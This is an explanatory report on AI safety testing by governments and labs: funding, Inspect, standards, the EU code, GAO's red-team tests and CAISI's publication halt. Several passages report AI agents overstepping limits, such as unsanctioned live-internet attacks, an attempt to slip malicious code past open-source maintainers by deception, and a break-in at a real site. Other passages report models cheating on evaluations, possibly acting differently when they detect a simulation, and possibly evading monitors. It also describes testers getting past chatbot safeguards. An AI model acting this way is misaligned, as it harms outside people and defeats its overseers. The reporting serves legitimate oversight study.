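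In February 2026 the British government said the fund had grown to £27 million and announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI had contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. A researcher who needs a large grant might hesitate to study a weakness that embarrasses a funder. Pooling the money reduces that risk because no company picks the researchers who might criticize it. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect how projects were selected and would pay for more of those that had already passed selection.

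Grants also spread expertise beyond the few organizations that can examine unreleased models. But they don't provide access to those models, so they suit work that needs only public materials, such as a mathematical theory of trustworthy AI.

### Inspect, the software anyone can use

In May 2024, UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, free of charge and under a license that lets anyone modify it, including companies. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

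1. A *dataset* contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers.
2. A *solver* determines how the model works on them. It may simply ask each question, or it may give the model tools and let it try repeatedly.
3. A *scorer* compares the result with the correct answer, or has another model grade it.

Suppose two laboratories report different scores for the same model on the same questions. If both used Inspect and published their code, they could check whether one had allowed more attempts or graded more generously. Without the code, they might need weeks to find the reason. The paper on faithfulness and verbosity released its Inspect evaluation code to help others reproduce and extend the work.

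Because the software is separate from the test questions, a government can publish the software and keep the questions secret. Inspect also gets more useful as more people use it and report its faults. In June 2026, AISI also released parts of the other research software behind its evaluations. But shared software doesn't guarantee a good test, because a badly chosen set of questions will produce the same misleading score in every laboratory that runs it.

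Companies also build shared tests among themselves. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work on AILuminate, a family of safety and security benchmarks, with MLCommons, the consortium that took part in Google's double-blind pilot.

### How NIST drafts a voluntary standard

Software can make two tests run the same way, but people still have to agree on what a good test is, and standards record such agreements. NIST mostly writes guidelines, which people often call standards, while formal standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

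The NIST consortium is one way for companies to influence the guidelines. Organizations that joined at the start wrote to NIST describing the expertise, data or tools they could offer, then signed a research agreement. The members included the main labs, chip makers, universities and civil society groups. The consortium began with five working groups, on the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Members advise, but NIST's staff write the documents and decide what goes into them.

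NIST followed the usual steps in writing its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the dangers of AI systems. It asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and two full drafts in 2022, and released the final version in January 2023. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. Staff read the comments and revised the text, but there was no vote, and NIST could reject a suggestion no matter how many companies supported it.

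ISO gives participants more formal power. National delegations, which often include company employees, work through the comments and vote on the draft, which fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. A standard typically takes about three years. NIST needed only 18 months for its framework, but several generations of AI models can appear even in 18 months.

Both routes favor organizations that can spare people to attend meetings and write long comments. A lab may have a team for this, while a hospital that will have to use the standard may send nobody. Labs have to be involved because they know what is technically feasible. But when most of the detailed comments come from one side, officials can mistake that side's preferences for general agreement.

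CAISI is now trying to do this work for AI agents. In February 2026, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to make agents secure and *interoperable*, meaning that products from different companies can work together (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Suppose a traveler's agent books a room through a hotel's agent. The hotel needs to know whom the traveler's agent represents and how much it may spend, and both sides need protection against web pages with hidden instructions. If every company solved these problems separately, the hotel would need a different security check for each brand of agent.

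The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI asked for public comments on agent security early in 2026, and NIST's cybersecurity center asked for comments on how agents should prove their identity. The results will probably appear piece by piece, which may be sensible because guidance on identity can be useful before anyone agrees on how to measure whether an agent is safe.

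In January 2026 CAISI also published draft practices for automated benchmark tests and gave the public two months to comment. The practices cover how to choose a test, run it and report the results. If evaluators adopt them, scores from different evaluators, such as Scale and a university, should be easier to compare.

### From voluntary text to European rule

A voluntary standard gains force when a contract or law refers to it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is tied more closely to law than most, because the AI Act called for such a code from the start. The Act sets broad duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the code explains in detail how they can meet them.

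The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and collected comments after each one. Labs submitted written comments, as other participants did, and also attended separate workshops with the lead drafters. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

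Some of the EU code of practice came from the labs' own practice. Several labs had already written safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities they would watch for and how they would respond. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. The code's safety chapter asks each signatory to write one, follow it and send it to the AI Office. Doing so is now part of a recognized way to comply with European law.

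The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*. The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

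Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. Signatories get a simpler way to show compliance and a clearer idea of what officials will look for. The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signing became more valuable in August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine companies took effect.

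### Did the labs weaken the code?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that separate workshops had given the model companies privileged access. They said other participants had far less chance to discuss the text, and that industry pressure had weakened the drafts.

The clearest example is the list of risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the compulsory list covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks for companies to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected.

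One legal argument for the shorter list is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, while much discrimination comes from simpler systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. Other parts of the Act deal with those systems. The final code also tells companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the compulsory four, but the company decides whether such a risk is serious enough to need a full assessment.

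The rules on outside testing are a similar compromise. The final code requires independent external evaluators for the most capable models, but a company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The second exception reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but it also gives companies less reason to help end it.

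The drafting history can't show how much of this was due to lobbying. Drafters may change a text because a company pressed them or because its engineers pointed out a real mistake. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which happened, because they can compare the drafts but did not hear the arguments in the separate workshops. But Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's partial signature show that the companies didn't get everything they wanted.

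## Does the collaboration make AI safer, and what does it cost?

A standard may take years to affect anyone's safety. Testing should show results sooner, because the company fixes the flaws that outsiders report. But the benefit is hard to measure, since nobody sees the same model released without the test. Without outside testing, OpenAI might have found the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent itself a month later, or a criminal might have found them first.

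Most accounts of success also come from the participants. When OpenAI described its work with the two institutes in 2025, it listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results. Companies, and institutes that need their budgets renewed, have little reason to write about a test that took up a company's engineers' time for six weeks and found nothing new. So the published cases are probably better than average.

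### Telling a real gain from a reported one

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The test found something new | A dated list of the flaws the lab already knew about |
| The repair worked | A fresh team needs much longer to break the repaired product than the old one |
| The test changed the release | A launch plan written before the test, to compare with what the lab did |
| The public is safer | Less successful misuse of tested models than of similar untested ones |

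Evidence that government testing reduces serious misuse of AI is almost impossible to get. Such misuse is rare, so a year without an attack shows little. Labs also tend to submit their most capable models for testing, which makes tested and untested models hard to compare.

The first claim is easier to check if the lab and the institute search separately and then compare their lists. Suppose the lab finds 12 flaws and the institute finds 10, of which 4 are also on the lab's list. The institute has added 6. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. The institute found 4 of the lab's 12, so it seems to find about a third of all flaws. Since it found 10, the total would be about 30. The two teams have found 18 between them, which leaves about 12. If the overlap had been 8, the institute would have added only 2, and the same calculation would leave just one flaw undiscovered.

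Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. For software, the estimate is usually too low because both teams find the easy flaws first. But officials would still learn more from a low estimate than from a statement that testers found "more than a dozen" weaknesses.

### A test without the companies' help

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the AI products ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, reports that in under 12 hours, each gave investigators information that could help someone plan an attack.

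GAO chose the products using survey and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and two to one about a physical attack on the electrical grid. The investigators combined the products' answers with outside sources and their own experience, then checked the resulting plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. They judged the plans largely viable. There were mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date when the supposed event was not taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

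The safeguards in all four products refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had received harmless answers, another third had been refused, and others had led the model to suggest something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

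One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safety measure or an error.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests were a snapshot, were too few to be statistically significant, and should not be used to rank the products. Even if the attempts were a random sample of what attackers do, GAO's four successes in four attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 40%, at 95% confidence. But a single success shows that a determined person can get past a safeguard.

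Anthropic's other, more serious objection is that GAO did not measure uplift, because it did not test what the same investigators could have achieved without AI. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It nevertheless says in its summary that the products assembled plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That may be true, but it is an estimate, and GAO says the information wasn't new.

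All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. GAO didn't verify this. A replay is also an easy test, because a real attacker would rewrite a request that failed.

The results are only limited evidence about government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had had testing agreements with the US government since 2024, while CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI only in May 2026. The two pairs can't be compared, because GAO did not disclose which product gave which answers and the scenarios differed. Explosives and physical attacks on the grid are also outside the institutes' main fields. The results don't show whether filters against biological weapons, which got months of joint work, would have held up better.

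### How far did companies keep their promises?

Companies' commitments to the White House, made from July 2023 onward, offer another way to check because they were public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used public information to score each company against a rubric based on its commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and each scored at least 60%.

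These scores measure what companies disclosed as much as what they did. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it could score worse than a company whose large policy staff described ordinary work in detail. A high score also doesn't show that the promise caused the behavior. The forum's members might have tested their models and published the results anyway, since they had formed the group for that sort of purpose.

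Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the commitments themselves. The wording was often too vague to make clear what a company had to do, and nobody set up a way to monitor progress or inform the public. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain what the companies had done to fulfill their promises. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of the remedies Wang and colleagues recommend, so the flaw is not inherent in voluntary agreements.

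More recent accounts from the companies don't fill the gap. In July 2026, Anthropic updated its summary of how its policies match the voluntary frameworks it has joined. The summary is long and often specific, and it names UK AISI, CAISI and METR as outside testers. But Anthropic chose what to include, and a list of policies doesn't show how often they worked.

### When the tests went wrong

Five days after that update, an outside test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other models turned out to have affected real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations.

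Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

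By run, the figures are 9 of 43 for Mythos 5, or about one in five, and 1 of 35 for Sol. These are not general failure rates. Most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used things it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the behavior had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. General network monitoring caught it, and nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran.

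Several of the causes were AISI's own decisions. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed which networks were in scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. AISI says the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

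The software developer Simon Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions and thought the result was entirely predictable given that setup. AISI says that open access had been common practice in frontier evaluations and that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models, but admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had at least one recent reason to do so, because on 21 July, a week before the alert, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

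Irregular, the private evaluator, reported a different failure to OpenAI on 29 July. Its test was supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration mistake left a connection open. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the test.

| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | A configuration mistake |
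| What the models were told | Which networks were in scope, but not how to use the internet | That they had no internet access |
| Known effect | Attempts to deceive real people; no resulting harm found | A break-in at a real website; no impact found beyond that site's data |
| First response | Stopped the runs and isolated the machines | Paused the evaluations and began repairs |

Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations after a mistake left a third party's test environment online, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anthropic then temporarily halted outside cyber tests.

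In these incidents, the collaboration burdened people who were not part of it. The maintainer who turned down the code had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. But ending outside tests would not remove the danger, because labs run similar tests themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month came from OpenAI's own evaluation.

AISI promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also planned an independent review by METR. Some of these changes are already visible. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI ran every evaluation with the internet off in tests of two newer OpenAI models, published in December. Those tests also had a configuration mistake, which gave the models more access inside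 the simulated network than AISI intended, but it affected only the result because the models had no route to the internet.

OpenAI said it would review how it approves requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident. In August it said it would also recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier evaluations. Irregular is writing a paper on safe practice.

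### Did the findings change a release?

The July incident also seems to have helped AISI design a better test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the institute tested it in a simulation where it could attack software outside the scope of its task without affecting any live system. Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing a model's behavior.

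The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 successes in 48 runs each. If those are the actual counts, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Astra was the only one of the three that asked for permission, and it often did so before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning included the observation that the reply was probably automated. The model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

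AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The test also ran without the classifiers meant to block such activity in the released product.

OpenAI's own safety report on Astra, however, described the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehavior and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the security company Socket. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

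Both results can be right, because a model can behave better in ordinary work but worse under pressure. OpenAI measured how often things went wrong across a large amount of fairly ordinary work, while AISI tested a situation chosen because an earlier model had misbehaved in a similar one. AISI's finding matters more for a release decision if customers will give the model long, difficult tasks with little supervision.

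It is unclear whether AISI's finding affected the release. OpenAI took several precautions that would address it. In August it paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The monitoring system for customers can pause or end a task when it detects signs of serious misalignment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI took these steps before AISI published its report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI may have had the results earlier and acted on them, or it may have planned the same precautions because of its own incident at Hugging Face.

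OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade them. AISI also warned that monitoring and containment could become less reliable as models improve.

A test can be useful even if the lab changes nothing, because other people can act on the result. AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the well-protected network of a research company, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to revisit their risk assessments, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

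The centre also warned against reading too much into the result, because the range had no security staff watching for intruders and the models had their safeguards switched off. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cyber use two weeks before the results appeared. British organizations therefore got the warning after the model was on sale.

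UNIAN also reports that a team spent five months building the range and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last at least several more months. The 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000, at a median of $168 each. Most of the expense is the experts' time, and stronger models can make their work obsolete as soon as it is finished.

### Do testers go easy on the companies they depend on?

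An evaluator that needs a lab's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" and says this made a deep evaluation possible. The thanks may be deserved, but readers can't know whether a harsher report would have led to less access next time. Critics similarly complained that American aviation officials relied too much on Boeing's own staff to certify its aircraft.

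*Regulatory capture* is economists' term for public policy coming to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on how AI companies influence policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials work on), and nine mentioned control over information. Because these are experts' impressions, they show where to look for capture but don't measure how much there is.

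A company can influence government testing by supplying the list of forbidden questions, which helps decide what the testers look for, or by publishing the only account of a test, which controls what the public learns. Most testing institutes are not regulators, so they have no rules to relax, but a company could still benefit from a mild or late report.

UK AISI's record is some evidence against the criticism. It published an unflattering finding about Astra, and by December it had tested Astra's successor with the safeguards off, so OpenAI had evidently not cut off its access. It also published a detailed account of its own failure in July. If dependence affects its reports, it may affect their timing more than their content, since the finding about Astra came out only after the launch.

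OpenAI's new security conditions for outside tests could increase the dependence. After July, a lab can reasonably ask how a tester will contain its model. But a lab that approves each request for internet access or lowered safeguards gets more say in how hard the test will be. That risk would be smaller if several labs and institutes agreed on the conditions in advance, and OpenAI has said it will bring those groups together to discuss shared practices.

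### Does a government test lend a product unearned credit?

A company can publicize a government test without reporting the results. Anthropic's summary of its commitments, for example, lists the British and American institutes among its outside testers. A hospital choosing an AI product might take that as official approval, although the institutes may have looked only at weapons and hacking, not at whether the product gives sound medical advice. GAO's results show how far a product can fall short in areas that got less attention.

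The institutes can answer that they don't certify anything, and that a company loses credit when its results are bad. AISI's public reports usually explain their limits at length. Its report on Zero Energy, for instance, notes that the range had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. This defense works only when the institute publishes a report. Otherwise, customers learn about the test from the company and have no way to find out whether it covered only one narrow danger or whether the testers ran out of time.

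It would help if a lab that mentions a government test had to give the date, the subject and the version tested, and say whether the institute has published its findings. An agreement could require this without revealing any secrets.

### Does secrecy keep results from other researchers?

Others may be unable to check even a published result. GAO had a good reason to withhold its prompts, since they could help someone repeat the attacks, but without them other researchers can't repeat the tests. Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. By contrast, CAISI's cooperation with OpenAI gave the company the details it needed for its repairs.

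UK AISI responds by sharing its methods when it can't share everything it finds. Besides Inspect, it has released Transect, which helps researchers follow what an agent did during a long test, and a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their containers. Three months after the July incident, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, which other evaluators can use to avoid the same mistakes.

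A university that has only the tools and explanations still can't check a result such as the 29.2% for Astra, because it lacks the helpful-only model and the secret questions. A second evaluator with the same access as the first could check it. GAO could also share its prompts confidentially with the four companies and with an institute such as CAISI, which could test whether the repairs work against new wording as well as the original.

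## What happened when the US testing center lost its leaders and stopped publishing?

CAISI would be a natural choice to repeat GAO's tests, since it has agreements with the companies and has found serious flaws in their products. But the center lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by late November it had gone four months without publishing an evaluation of an AI model. Its confidential testing seems to have continued.

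### Two directors gone in three months

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump returned to office. Press reports that month said NIST was planning large cuts among recently hired staff, which would have been especially damaging to a young institute. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (8 November 2026) mentions departures from the center but gives no number.

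After the renaming of June 2025, the center's priorities moved toward helping American AI compete. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
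- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the fourth item on the list comes close to addressing whether an American model is dangerous. The list understates that part of the center's work, because the center was testing unreleased American models at the time.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director. The White House forced him out four days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

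Some concern was reasonable, since the director of a testing center can see the unreleased models of a former employer's rivals. But giving up the shares removed the financial conflict. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, and the government already has trouble hiring them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Engineers considering a government job might now worry about losing it within a week.

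Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Ro Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His letter to the commerce secretary (2026) first called the departure a resignation and later cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall.

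Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director of the center. He was still doing both jobs in November.

### When publication stopped, and why

Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop releasing its model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June 2026. Trump had signed the executive order on 2 June, so the instruction probably came within the following week.

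At least one senator asked about the reported halt before August, when the Associated Press says Congress's first questions came. On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, supporting a strong role for the NSA and asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Senate Democrats led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assessed frontier models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). On 13 August Khanna asked why officials had blocked the center's reports and requested an answer by 1 September.

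The Journal's sources described a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control, and thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and worked closely together, but did not explain why the reports had to stop.

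If the halt was meant to last only while officials implemented the order, it could have ended in August, when the White House declared its testing framework complete. In November, the Associated Press found that the halt was still in effect.

There is one complication. The center published two model assessments in July, after the halt began. The table lists its main public evaluations.

| Date | Subject | What the center reported |
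|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Unreleased American models, tested with UK AISI | Results of joint tests before release |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | They trailed American models in performance, cost and security |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A comparison with American models |
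| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | Hacking ability well below that of the best American models |

As of 15 November, NIST's list of AI news showed no later evaluation. On 24 November, the newest item on the center's own page was still the assessment of GLM-5.2. Fall's resignation may partly explain this, because it became public the same week as the Kimi K3 report. A center with a part-time acting director may finish fewer reports, or have nobody willing to argue for releasing them.

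### What the public lost

Even before the halt, the public learned little about unreleased American models. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but from September 2025 onward the main ones it published were about Chinese models. With the halt, the public mostly lost a government comparison of Chinese and American AI, and the chance that the new testing agreements would lead to public reports on American models too.

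A company choosing a cheap model for customer service could learn about specific security risks from those comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task.

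Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also used the evaluation for a political purpose, announcing that "American AI dominates". The figures can still be useful to a buyer.

The July reports show why timing matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out a month after Z.ai released the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out one week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for releasing the weights. This gave security teams at least a few days to prepare for a model that, in one attempt out of ten, took over the simulated company network in "The Last Ones".

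Officials have not said why they allowed these two reports. One possible reason is that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate". Another is that a report on a Chinese model with public weights reveals no American company's secrets.

The Kimi K3 report also included results for American models with their safeguards switched off. The most capable ones averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", while Kimi K3 averaged 17. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, these American models developed attacks that could run any code on the target for an average of 20, while Kimi K3 developed none. Officials were evidently willing in July to reveal roughly how well American models could hack, which weakens the security argument for withholding every score.

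Khanna's narrower complaint, based on press reports, was that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The DeepSeek evaluation had found that the company's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The key findings on GLM-5.2 that CAISI (2026) summarized in July cover capabilities, safeguards and security but not political content, which fits his complaint. The Action Plan specifically mentions this kind of evaluation, so dropping it would be hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. Khanna's letter also shows how a member of Congress can use a public report. He quoted the July finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking, and asked what the Commerce Department planned to do about it.

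NIST had withheld AI safety results before. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at a NIST exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the report told Wired that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. This was a separate NIST program and the account depends on anonymous sources, but it suggests that officials can hold back a report without being ordered to.

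### Who runs the center now?

The center belongs to the Commerce Department, but White House officials have reportedly helped run it since about April 2026. The Information reported that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it then, according to a Reuters summary of 12 October published by CNA. Three unnamed senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions on AI.

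The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who said people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and the earlier one may describe the same change before and after it took effect. An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one because there may be no document stating who can change a finding or hold back a report.

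Critics told the Associated Press they feared that politics could influence decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being close to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

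No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. The publication halt is the best evidence of political control, but it is weak evidence of industry influence, because officials who wanted more attention to security reportedly ordered it while OpenAI was lobbying to protect the center. Excessive secrecy looks like a more immediate risk than softened findings, although secrecy would also make softened findings harder to detect.

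Britain's testing institute, UK AISI, is close to political leaders and still publishes. It is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Over the summer of 2026, AISI published its own research and the account of its July failure. The White House could likewise bring CAISI's leaders closer and let them publish again.

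### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump gave another official a say in AI policy by making Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. Clayton leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The White House says Trump has formally established the force and has asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

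The force's authority over CAISI is unclear. Suppose the center's testers found a serious danger in a model three days before its launch. They might tell Raman, their acting director; Kratsios and Cairncross, the officials they report to; or Clayton, the coordinator. Unless these people have agreed on who calls the company, it could get the warning late or get different advice from two officials.

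Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael showed model safety being treated as a national security matter that required secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. CAISI had already narrowed its work in that direction in 2025, so the force would reinforce that trend.

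### Ten million dollars a year

The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the number of frontier labs it had testing agreements with grew from none to five. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million.

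Two estimates of the gap with Britain imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million if the center has $10 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the center, which implies almost $90 million if the center has $15 million. The ratios differ because of the loan.

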